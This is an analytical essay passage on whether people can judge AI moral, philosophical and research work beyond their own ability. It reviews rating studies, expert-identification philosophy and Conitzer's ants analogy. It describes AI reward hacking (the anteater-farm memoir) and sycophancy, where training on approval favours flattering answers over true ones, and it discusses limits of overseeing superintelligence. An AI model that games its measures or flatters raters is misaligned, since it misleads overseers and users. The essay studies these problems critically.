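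*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models are less often indifferent between outcomes, and treats this as progress towards a complete set of preferences. But if some outcomes can't be ranked against each other, a model that always prefers one of them may be making a mistake.

The rankings may also be less stable than they look. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets, but firmly in only 8. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging all the results hid this instability and made four of the models seem to have neat, very similar rankings.

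The study closest to the small-improvement argument is *Incoherent Values?* by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026). They wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as it improves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, meeting this standard in 80% of cases. GPT-5.4 met it in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with reasoning, and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 did better in both settings.

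The failures that Ajayi and colleagues interpret as incoherence may instead reflect a lack of preference, because the models had to pick one side every time. A model with no preference between a statement and its rival might pick the statement in one version and the rival in the next without contradicting itself. However, the models tended to make the same choice across all 20 trials of a pair, which looks more like preference than arbitrary picking. To find out whether any pairs were incomparable for a model, researchers would have to let it answer "neither", then improve one side slightly and ask again.

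## Judging work beyond the judge's own ability

When a model ranks neither of two options above the other, it may be right, or it may have missed a difference that a better judge would notice. Finding out which may not require someone who judges as well as the model, because people often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Many people who can't sing, for example, can tell a good singer from a bad one. If only someone who judges at least as well as the model could assess its work, nobody could assess a superintelligence's work on any question that lacks a test like checkmate or a proof check.

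The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* in August 2026 as a guest of the research organisation Forethought. The essay proposes a plan that relies on people's ability to recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. Its main example is Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good philosophy than to match.

People do seem able to judge work beyond their own ability, but only within a limited range. A chess beginner who loses to a strong club player knows that the club player is better, but probably couldn't tell the club player from the world champion by watching them play separate games. People also never find out about the good work they failed to recognise, so they probably overestimate how often they recognise it. The kind of work matters too. A singer's audience can hear what it is judging, but a reader who admires a philosopher's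 argument may be wrong about whether it is sound.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog puts current AI models somewhere below PhD students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. The "escalating ladder" is a plan for getting them much further:

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade AIs on them.
2. Developers modify the AIs to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
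3. These AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

The graders judge how well an AI reasons, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. They may still take a bad enough conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning went wrong. Developers could also build several ladders with different models and trust the answers the models converge on.

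The essay admits that this might not work. Perhaps the ideal utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Ladders could then lead to different conclusions and never converge on the truth. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this, because people who are competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and philosophy may be similar.

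Graders might also reach a level at which they can no longer recognise work better than their own. According to the essay, it would be a bit surprising if this ability abruptly stopped. But even occasional failures can add up. If each round of grading has a 95% chance of rewarding real skill rather than something that resembles it, the chance that all ten rounds do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A later grader might correct an earlier mistake, but the earlier graders will have trained that grader, perhaps to make the same mistake.

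### Shulman's plan

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for using superintelligent AIs to answer philosophical questions without anyone having to grade the answers. Developers would train several AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data slightly less well. The developers would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, in areas like mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs the questions whose answers nobody can check.

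Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but worries that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not work best for the rest. Science may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which reasoning alone can't supply. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might improve an AI's intuitions too. For example, a superintelligence presumably wouldn't neglect the size of a problem, as people often do because they can't picture it.

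Suppose two of Shulman's AIs each get 96% of the checkable questions right. One treats strong intuitions as evidence that a moral theory has to fit, while the other overrides them whenever they conflict with a simple theory. The first says a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and the second says the surgeon may. The test scores give no reason to believe either of them. Even if the first had scored 97%, the extra point would seem irrelevant to whether the surgeon may kill the patient.

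The plan is better at eliminating bad reasoners. An AI that kept making mistakes in arithmetic and forecasting would be a poor choice to advise on pensions, whatever its moral views. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several top scorers, which would reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities but not of the errors they all share.

People would also have to decide what to do with an unwelcome answer. One reader of the essay predicts that a superintelligence will tell us moral realism is false and that philosophers like the author will refuse to accept it. People gain little by asking if they reject every answer they dislike, but accepting every answer would mean accepting the mistaken ones too.

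### A novice and two experts

This difficulty is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't become an expert before deciding should choose between two experts who contradict each other. A member of parliament might be in this position if two AI systems disagreed about whether a reform would keep the state pension fund solvent until 2060.

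The MP could start with the systems' arguments. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't check. But the MP might notice that one system answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Language models usually answer quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right.

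The MP could also ask more systems, but Goldman warns about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

We can work this out with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the MP thinks solvency is as likely as not, and a system predicts solvency 80% of the time if the fund will stay solvent and 20% of the time if it won't. A prediction of solvency then multiplies the odds of solvency by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A second system might be a copy of the first, independent of it, or partly dependent on it. For example, it might agree with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong.

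| Who predicts solvency | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The system and a copy of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The system and a partly independent one | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two equally reliable, independent systems | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are probably only partly independent. Agreement between different models on the escalating ladder would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

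In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. At least in some cases, followers do seem to add evidence. If forty pension funds each tested several AI systems and all chose the same one, their choice is evidence that it is reliable, even though they now just repeat its forecasts.

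Interests can also bias a judgment. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A company that reports on the wisdom of its own AI has a similar interest in the result.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something. The novice can also infer that someone who keeps repairing broken air conditioners knows how, since there are so many wrong ways to repair one that luck is an unlikely explanation. The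 MP can't wait until 2060, but can check how accurate each system's five-year forecasts were.

Goldman thinks that once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to people those experts train or recommend. The ladder relies on a similar chain of recommendations, but it starts with human philosophers, who have no record of results that novices can check, such as predicted eclipses or repaired air conditioners.

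Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and expresses doubt that assessing rival experts will reliably lead novices to better-justified judgments.

### Why moral experts are harder to identify

The MP may also want to know whether the reform is fair to people who haven't been born yet. No one will ever be able to answer that just by observing what happens.

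In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Are there moral experts?*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath says that you can check a weather app by going outside and a cobbler by wearing the shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give different answers to moral questions, and the only way to tell which of them is more reliable seems to be to use your own moral judgment. Your judgment doesn't provide what McGrath earlier called an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" (quoted in Sherman, 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*).

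One of the interviewers argues that someone with terrible moral judgment will probably pick advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one. The interviewer concludes that the people who can identify a moral expert are the ones who least need one. Michael Cholbi made much the same argument in 2007 and called it the credentials problem.

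In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) separates two conditions for moral expertise. The expert must know much more about right and wrong than most people, and other people must be justified in trusting the expert's advice. Cholbi quotes his own 2007 comparison with a chair, which doesn't count as a chair if nobody can reliably sit on it. A superintelligence could meet only the first condition, if it were right about every moral question but gave us no good reason to believe it.

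He also explains why the comparison with science fails. Physicists can disagree about theories and still be experts, because their theories can predict the same observations. In ethics, the closest thing to an observation is a judgment about a particular case, such as that a certain lie was wrong. But people often consult a moral expert because they disagree about the case itself or don't know what to think about it.

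Credentials don't help much either. Singer has proposed five criteria for a moral expert: logical reasoning, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who easily meet all five disagree with each other about all kinds of moral questions. The escalating ladder has the same weakness because it grades AIs on much the same skills, so an AI could get top marks at every stage and still be wrong about what people owe to future pensioners.

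McGrath thinks the difference between morality and other subjects is one of degree, and she has suggested a partial remedy. If you have often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and have usually come to share the friend's view after more thought or experience, you have some reason to think the friend is right where you still disagree. But you might also have changed your mind because the friend is persuasive, and this is a bigger worry with an AI, which could be far more persuasive than any friend. Coming to agree with the AI after visiting a nursing home is better evidence that it is right than coming to agree after an hour of conversation with it.

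The interviewers also ask about utilitarians, who were often ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham took the suffering of animals seriously, and John Stuart Mill argued for the rights of women. McGrath agrees that this counts in favour of their view, though she would want to compare their record with that of the Kantians. But the utilitarians' record is good only by today's moral standards, so it isn't an independent check either.

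Sherman shows that people can sometimes identify a *worse* judge even if they can't identify an expert. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. Misinformation about race also supported slavery, and people today can see that it was false. An MP could likewise give less weight to an AI's verdicts if they depended on false claims or always suited the company that made it. This would rule out some systems without settling which of the others is best.

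### Is a correct verdict enough?

Even if people found an AI with reliably correct moral verdicts, they might still wonder whether they should accept a verdict they don't understand.

McGrath's example is a man who thinks eating meat is fine but stops because his wife tells him it is wrong. He knows everything she knows about farming and animals, and takes only her moral judgment as his own. McGrath calls this pure moral deference. It seems odd, whereas turning left because his wife has a better sense of direction does not. If morality were only a matter of taste, that would explain the oddness, since it makes no sense to like a soup because someone else does. But McGrath is a moral realist, and thinks deferring about morality can in principle give people knowledge, as deferring about physics does.

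Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, emphasises what the man lacks. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she considers several explanations of what might be wrong with trusting other people's moral claims. One is that we should try to gain and use moral understanding ourselves. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she takes this understanding to be a set of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't just have access to one.

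*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony can give people knowledge but not understanding. This makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but it doesn't show that doing so is bad or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. A man who gave up meat on his wife's word can still think about why she is right.

David Enoch (2014) goes further in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, arguing from the duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. Suppose a doctor makes the right decision in 80% of ethically difficult cases, but would make it in 95% by following an adviser. If she insisted on her own judgment, she would wrong 15 more patients in every hundred. Enoch thinks deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, all else being equal, and can even be admirable.

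Moral deference may also seem odd for a simpler reason. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares it to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are, which would be odd on any subject. If that is why it seems odd, deferring to a superintelligence should stop seeming odd once people know it is a much better moral judge.

Hills is mainly concerned with what makes a person virtuous, while Enoch is concerned with the risk to others. Enoch's concern seems more important for choosing between solutions. A pensioner cares whether the reform is fair, and probably cares much less whether the minister understands why. But understanding also has practical uses. A minister who knows why the reform is fair can notice when a rise in life expectancy makes it unfair, while one who has only the AI's verdict has to ask again. And Enoch's argument helps only once somebody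 has identified the better judge.

### Prewitt's measurement problem

Matt Prewitt argues that nobody ever could identify an AI as the better judge of values. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, accepts that people make mistakes about art and morality, so an AI could in principle do better than we do. His argument that we couldn't know it runs roughly as follows:

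1. To find out whether an AI judges values better than people do, we need a metric, an authority or our own judgment.
2. A metric measures something else, such as whether a painting has features that people associate with beauty. Anyone who chooses the metric has already taken a view about what beauty is.
3. An authority works like a metric. "Beauty is what the Politburo says is beautiful" avoids the question of what is actually beautiful.
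4. Our own judgment is fallible, and it is what we were comparing the AI with.

Therefore, we can never be confident that the AI is better.

The argument assumes that people can be wrong about values. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks beauty is whatever each person likes, since an AI could be tested on how well it predicts what people like. Realists have to answer it, as do antirealists who think a person can be mistaken about what their own values imply.

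Prewitt also warns that the tests may only appear to succeed. Thinking about what is good takes effort, so as AIs get better at predicting people's moral verdicts, more people may adopt the AI's verdicts instead of reaching their own. Suppose a test measures how often an AI agrees with people, and the AI agrees with 70% of the verdicts that people reach on their own. If half the population starts copying the AI, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, even though the AI hasn't changed. If nine in ten copy it, agreement rises to 97%.

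Researchers could avoid this error by testing the AI only against people who hadn't consulted it. They would have to find such people, though, and would still be measuring agreement rather than whether anyone was right.

Chess players also learn from machines, and Prewitt doesn't object to that. They can be sure that the best engines play better than they do, because the rules determine who wins. Someone who adopts an AI's moral views can't be sure that those views are better than their own, and may be improving like a chess student or getting worse like "citizens in thrall to a demagogue".

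The argument applies equally to human judges. If the judge were a wise grandmother instead of an AI, the same steps would imply that her family can never be confident that she judges better than they do. They would also imply that a woman of forty can't be confident that her moral judgment is better than it was at fourteen. Most people would reject one of the steps rather than accept these conclusions.

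Prewitt says that we let other humans influence our judgments "routinely (and rightly, and necessarily)", so he needs to explain why AI is different. His explanation is that people are social agents who stand behind their values, and that letting AI shape those values would damage the social fabric. This may be a good reason for people to make up their own minds, but it doesn't support his claim that there can't be a perfect test of moral skill, because it would be just as good a reason if such a test existed.

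A better reason to treat the two differently is that many more people would rely on the same AI. If the grandmother is wrong about when lying is acceptable, she misleads one family, and the neighbours may point it out. If a billion people ask the same AI, they can all make the same mistake at once, and few people may be left to disagree. That is a strong argument for keeping some judges independent. Prewitt also wants this, and hopes people will come to see deferring to AI about values as "uncool".

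Prewitt is more convincing when he says that we will never have a *sure* yardstick. But he also writes that efforts to measure an AI's value judgments "will never tell us anything worth taking seriously", which doesn't follow. If people find that an AI's verdicts rest on false claims, or change when someone rewords the question, they have learned something about how far to trust it.

### Humans who serve ants

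An MP who can't tell whether a pension reform is fair still knows what a pension is, and a mathematician who can't follow a proof may be able to read the statement it proves. But the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would probably have options that people couldn't even describe properly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he points out that no human can give an example of an option that humans couldn't dream of, so he asks readers to imagine that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans stand for superintelligent AI and the ants for us. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts.

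Conitzer imagines seven memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways. In the second, the humans get great satisfaction from spearing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. An ant that judged the humans by the number of anteaters they killed would still rate them very highly. The humans are reward hacking, but the ants could not have seen it coming, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they can't grasp the concept of an anteater farm.

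In the fifth memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that the ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony. They aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

The ants might have done better by judging results, as Goldman's novice does with the repaired air conditioner, since even an ant might notice that fewer ants were dying. But judging only by results would give them less protection against the anteater farms, which also produce a result ants like, dead anteaters. People who supervise a superintelligence could face the same choice. They may miss the best solutions if they approve only methods they understand, but if they approve anything with good results, they may accept a solution with terrible effects that they didn't measure.

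The humans in the sixth memoir may do anything that leaves the ants' most important concepts alone. The Ant Hill is sacred, so the humans don't touch it. To protect the ants, they fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun changes. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different ant hills, but the humans can't offer this because it would violate the ants' existing concepts. A medieval village that declared its well sacred might similarly have ruled out piped water.

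The seventh memoir is by a spaceship engineer. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably like some of their group to travel close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for these travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The ants can't understand the question, so the Council has given up asking them and interprets their behaviour instead, though its members disagree about how to interpret it.

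Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what the ants would want here, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different from actual ants. The same doubt arises about what people would want if they knew everything. The Council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

The ants on the spaceship are in a worse position than the residents of the coastal town, because they don't understand the problem, the solution or the result. The residents couldn't follow the AI's simulation of tides and silt, but they understood what drowning was, so they knew what the marsh was supposed to achieve.

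Conitzer thinks much depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, and people may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. They might still dislike the answer. Conitzer asks whether we would accept that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a certain kind of lizard. If there are no moral facts, nothing independent of us can guide the AI in cases our instructions don't cover, so unintended bad consequences will probably be harder to avoid.

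### Milder kinds of superintelligence

One objection to the analogy is that people can learn, while ants mostly can't. Humans once had no concept of infectious disease either, and now schoolchildren understand it. Conitzer accepts that the analogy applies only to AI that surpasses us roughly as much as we surpass ants, and he describes five milder possibilities that people who work on controlling AI may have in mind.

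In one scenario, AI imitates people extremely well but understands little. It could still be dangerous because of its speed and scale, but it wouldn't have ideas that don't fit human concepts. In another, AI is far better than people at some things, such as engineering, and worse at others. People could then judge its work in the areas where they were still ahead. Conitzer considers this scenario more realistic than one in which AI surpasses us in everything but only by a little.

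An AI might also be able to build a superintelligence without being one. Such an AI could give people some help, but Conitzer expects it to know roughly as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence. This is a problem for the escalating ladder, which depends on each generation being able to judge the next.

An AI might surpass us intellectually in every way and still not know what it is like to be human, as a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. People would then know something relevant that the AI didn't. Bentham's Bulldog has a similar worry, that an AI unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad. The essay answers that models trained on human writing already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad, and that if moral reflection requires consciousness, we should leave that reflection to conscious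 AIs.

In the most hopeful case for human judges, AI would understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still give useful input on its proposals, given enough time and help. This would require that nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its development.

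People can also judge quantum physics successfully, even though they find it very hard to understand, because physicists can compare its predictions with measurements. If a superintelligence proposed a way of life as strange to us as quantum physics, people could test the superintelligence's predictions about health or income in the same way, but they could not measure whether that way of life was good.

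## What human ratings of AI work show

When researchers can't measure whether an answer is good, they often ask people to rate it or to choose between two answers. AI has done well in several of these experiments. People have rated its moral advice above a professional ethicist's, and experts have rated its research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The strength of this evidence depends on who the raters were, what they knew about who wrote the answers, and whether anyone later checked their judgments.

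### A language model and a newspaper ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine hundred people rated the advice without knowing who had written it. On average, they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The two differed significantly on every quality except nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

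The raters didn't know the source of the advice, so prejudice for or against machines can't explain the result. But they were members of the public with no special training in ethics, and none of them had to live with the advice. When they called a piece of advice "correct", they may have been responding to how well it was explained. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with some skepticism.

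Good writing may account for some of the preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, again without naming the source. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

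Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write like him. They used only columns published after the model's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned his answers in training. Their raters included business students and specialists (clergy and academics who work on ethics).

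Participants who compared unlabelled advice from GPT-4 and Appiah chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time, the specialists 55.5% and the business students 51.3%. Only 11 specialists made this comparison, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Other participants rated single pieces of advice out of seven, and their ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly.

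This is better evidence that GPT-4 can write advice that people find as useful as an expert's. It still doesn't separate the substance of the advice from how well it was worded, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the label changes

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 members of the public into three groups.

| What the group saw | How often they chose the AI |
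|---|---|
| The dilemma, but no advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | 53.7% |

The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two groups said which advice was more useful. Some of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may therefore come from the change of question rather than from people overcoming their distrust of AI once they have read its advice.

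The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the labels showing who wrote each text explain the difference between the groups, which was about seven choices in every hundred.

Letting the label influence the verdict is sometimes reasonable. Someone who can't check every claim in a piece of advice has some reason to consider its source, just as an investor might trust the same share tip more from one friend than another. People may also want advice from a person who will have to answer for it. But if a town council wants to know which of two flood plans would save more lives, and its engineers can check both, the council would do better to judge the plans without labels.

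In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 153 raters to guess whether a person or an AI had written each answer to a set of dilemmas. Each answer included a short justification, and raters earned a few pence for every correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older of two GPT-3.5 models, and 71% of the time when they came from the newer one.

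Overall, raters agreed more with answers they believed a person had written, whether or not one had. But in the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. They often liked an AI answer and assumed a person had written it.

Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. It may be one, but people could also have based their guesses about who wrote an answer on whether they agreed with it. Someone who finds an answer cold or foolish may therefore guess that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw the labels.

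Both papers appeared in 2026, but they tested models from 2023 or earlier. Current models may well write more appealing advice.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Nobody followed up the people who had written to The Ethicist. With research ideas, someone can carry out the proposal and see what happens.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to each write one proposal on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. A system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them to pick the best. Another program then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and the study team checked that the human ideas had kept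 their content.

Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. They gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

There were already reasons for caution. Most of the human writers had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to separate the best ideas from the worst, the other half agreed with 56.1% of the verdicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A proposal's overall score was almost uncorrelated with its feasibility score (0.10) but strongly correlated with its excitement score (0.85).

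In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, to other researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

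| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended with higher ratings, but with only 43 projects, that lead could easily be due to chance. So the follow-up gives good evidence that the first reviewers were too generous to the AI's ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

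The reviewers' comments help explain the fall in ratings. Before the work was done, they often had to assume that a method would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Afterwards, the reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives or cost a great deal to run.

The AI also proposed attractive studies that were hard to carry out. One of its ideas won praise because it would recruit native speakers of many languages to judge a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer complained about the lack of human judges. Researchers dropped a human study from six of the AI's ideas in this way. When Si and colleagues left those six out, ratings of the AI's ideas still fell significantly further than ratings of the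 human ones.

The later scores are also ratings, but the people who gave them could see the results. That makes them a much better test of whether an idea works, at least for small projects on how to prompt language models, the only kind the study covered.

### Later studies of research ideas

Researchers have since tried newer models, though nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals using only the literature up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers compared a sample of the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the human papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success.

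This looks like the reverse of the 2024 result, but the comparison was harder for the AI. Published papers have usually held up in their authors' own experiments, and researchers drop many ideas that fail without publishing them. Most of the models were also small, cheap ones. The reviewers weren't really blind, since they labelled the AI proposals as AI work in 86% of their reviews and the human papers in 39%. If they disliked AI work, that could have lowered the scores they gave it.

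Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the AI's proposals matched what researchers went on to publish. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the human papers best, yet reviewers rated them lowest of any model's. A proposal can therefore resemble what humans do next without humans thinking it is good. The reviewers expected the proposals with no human counterpart to be the least successful, which suggests that these were not good ideas that humans had missed. But nobody carried out those proposals, and reviewers' expectations had turned out to be wrong in 2024.

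*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 research proposals by student teams that worked with AI and 34 by teams that didn't. Human reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same marks. Revising a proposal for a week helped more than having an AI on the team. The comparison is rough, because the two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

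Chen and colleagues also had AI models review the proposals. One of them, GPT-4.1, gave higher marks to the AI-assisted proposals, but the human reviewers did not. A funding agency that relied on its ratings would give more money to applicants who used AI. The disagreement alone doesn't show which ratings were wrong, since the human reviewers could have missed something.

*HindSight* (2026) scores ideas without relying on judges' ratings, by checking whether they closely match influential papers that appeared later. By that measure, AI judges gave too much credit to ideas that merely sounded novel and too little to ideas that anticipated where research was going. But influence is also a proxy for quality, since an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score zero.

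### Answers that please

Ratings also shape the AI that people later rate, because developers train many models to give more of the kinds of answer that people marked highly or preferred in comparisons. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an unwanted result that researchers call sycophancy, in which some models have come to favour answers that appeal to raters over answers that are true.

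This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 people ask a question, and 70 of them already believe the correct answer while 30 believe a false one. They approve of an answer 90% of the time if it matches their belief and 40% of the time if it doesn't. One model always gives the correct answer, and another always gives the answer the user already believes.

| | Correct answers | Approvals |
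|---|---|---|
| Truthful model | 100 | 63 + 12 = 75 |
| Agreeable model | 70 | 63 + 27 = 90 |

Training on approval would therefore favour the agreeable model, another example of Goodhart's law, even though most of the raters were well informed and many of the others were willing to change their minds.

Developers can catch an agreeable model on factual questions by including some whose answers they already know. This is harder with moral questions. A woman who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly may be happier to hear that she didn't, and developers have no answer key to show that the model was flattering her.

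Flattery of this kind probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's success against Appiah, because the raters were judging advice to someone else and so had less reason to enjoy hearing that the letter writer was right. But advice can still please people by matching their moral opinions, or persuade them with confident prose. Persuasive answers are a particular problem for ratings because they can change the standard the rater judges them by.

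### AI judges and the human baseline

Researchers usually test AI judges by how well their ratings agree with people's. Some of these tests have made AI judges look better than humans on the items that people disagree about most.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the method of comparison could produce this advantage. The paper reanalysed three sets of ratings of software work. One set concerned commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain a change to a program. Six people and GPT-4 had rated 400 of these messages on how well they gave the reason for the change.

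The usual method measures how closely the AI agrees with the median of the six human marks for each message, then compares that with how closely the six people agree with one another. This comparison favors the AI, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than a single person.

He and colleagues gave the humans the same kind of target by measuring how closely each person agreed with the median of the other five. The results for the 200 most disputed messages are below, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

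| Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| The six people with one another | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 (before rounding) to 0.06, which is too small to be statistically significant.

Choosing the disputed items creates a second problem. Three people rated each of a set of code summaries, which describe in words what a piece of code does, and a summary counted as disputed if all three gave different marks. This guaranteed disagreement among the human raters, but the AI's mark played no part in the selection and could easily fall near the middle. On the disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.43 above the matched human baseline when judging whether the content was adequate.

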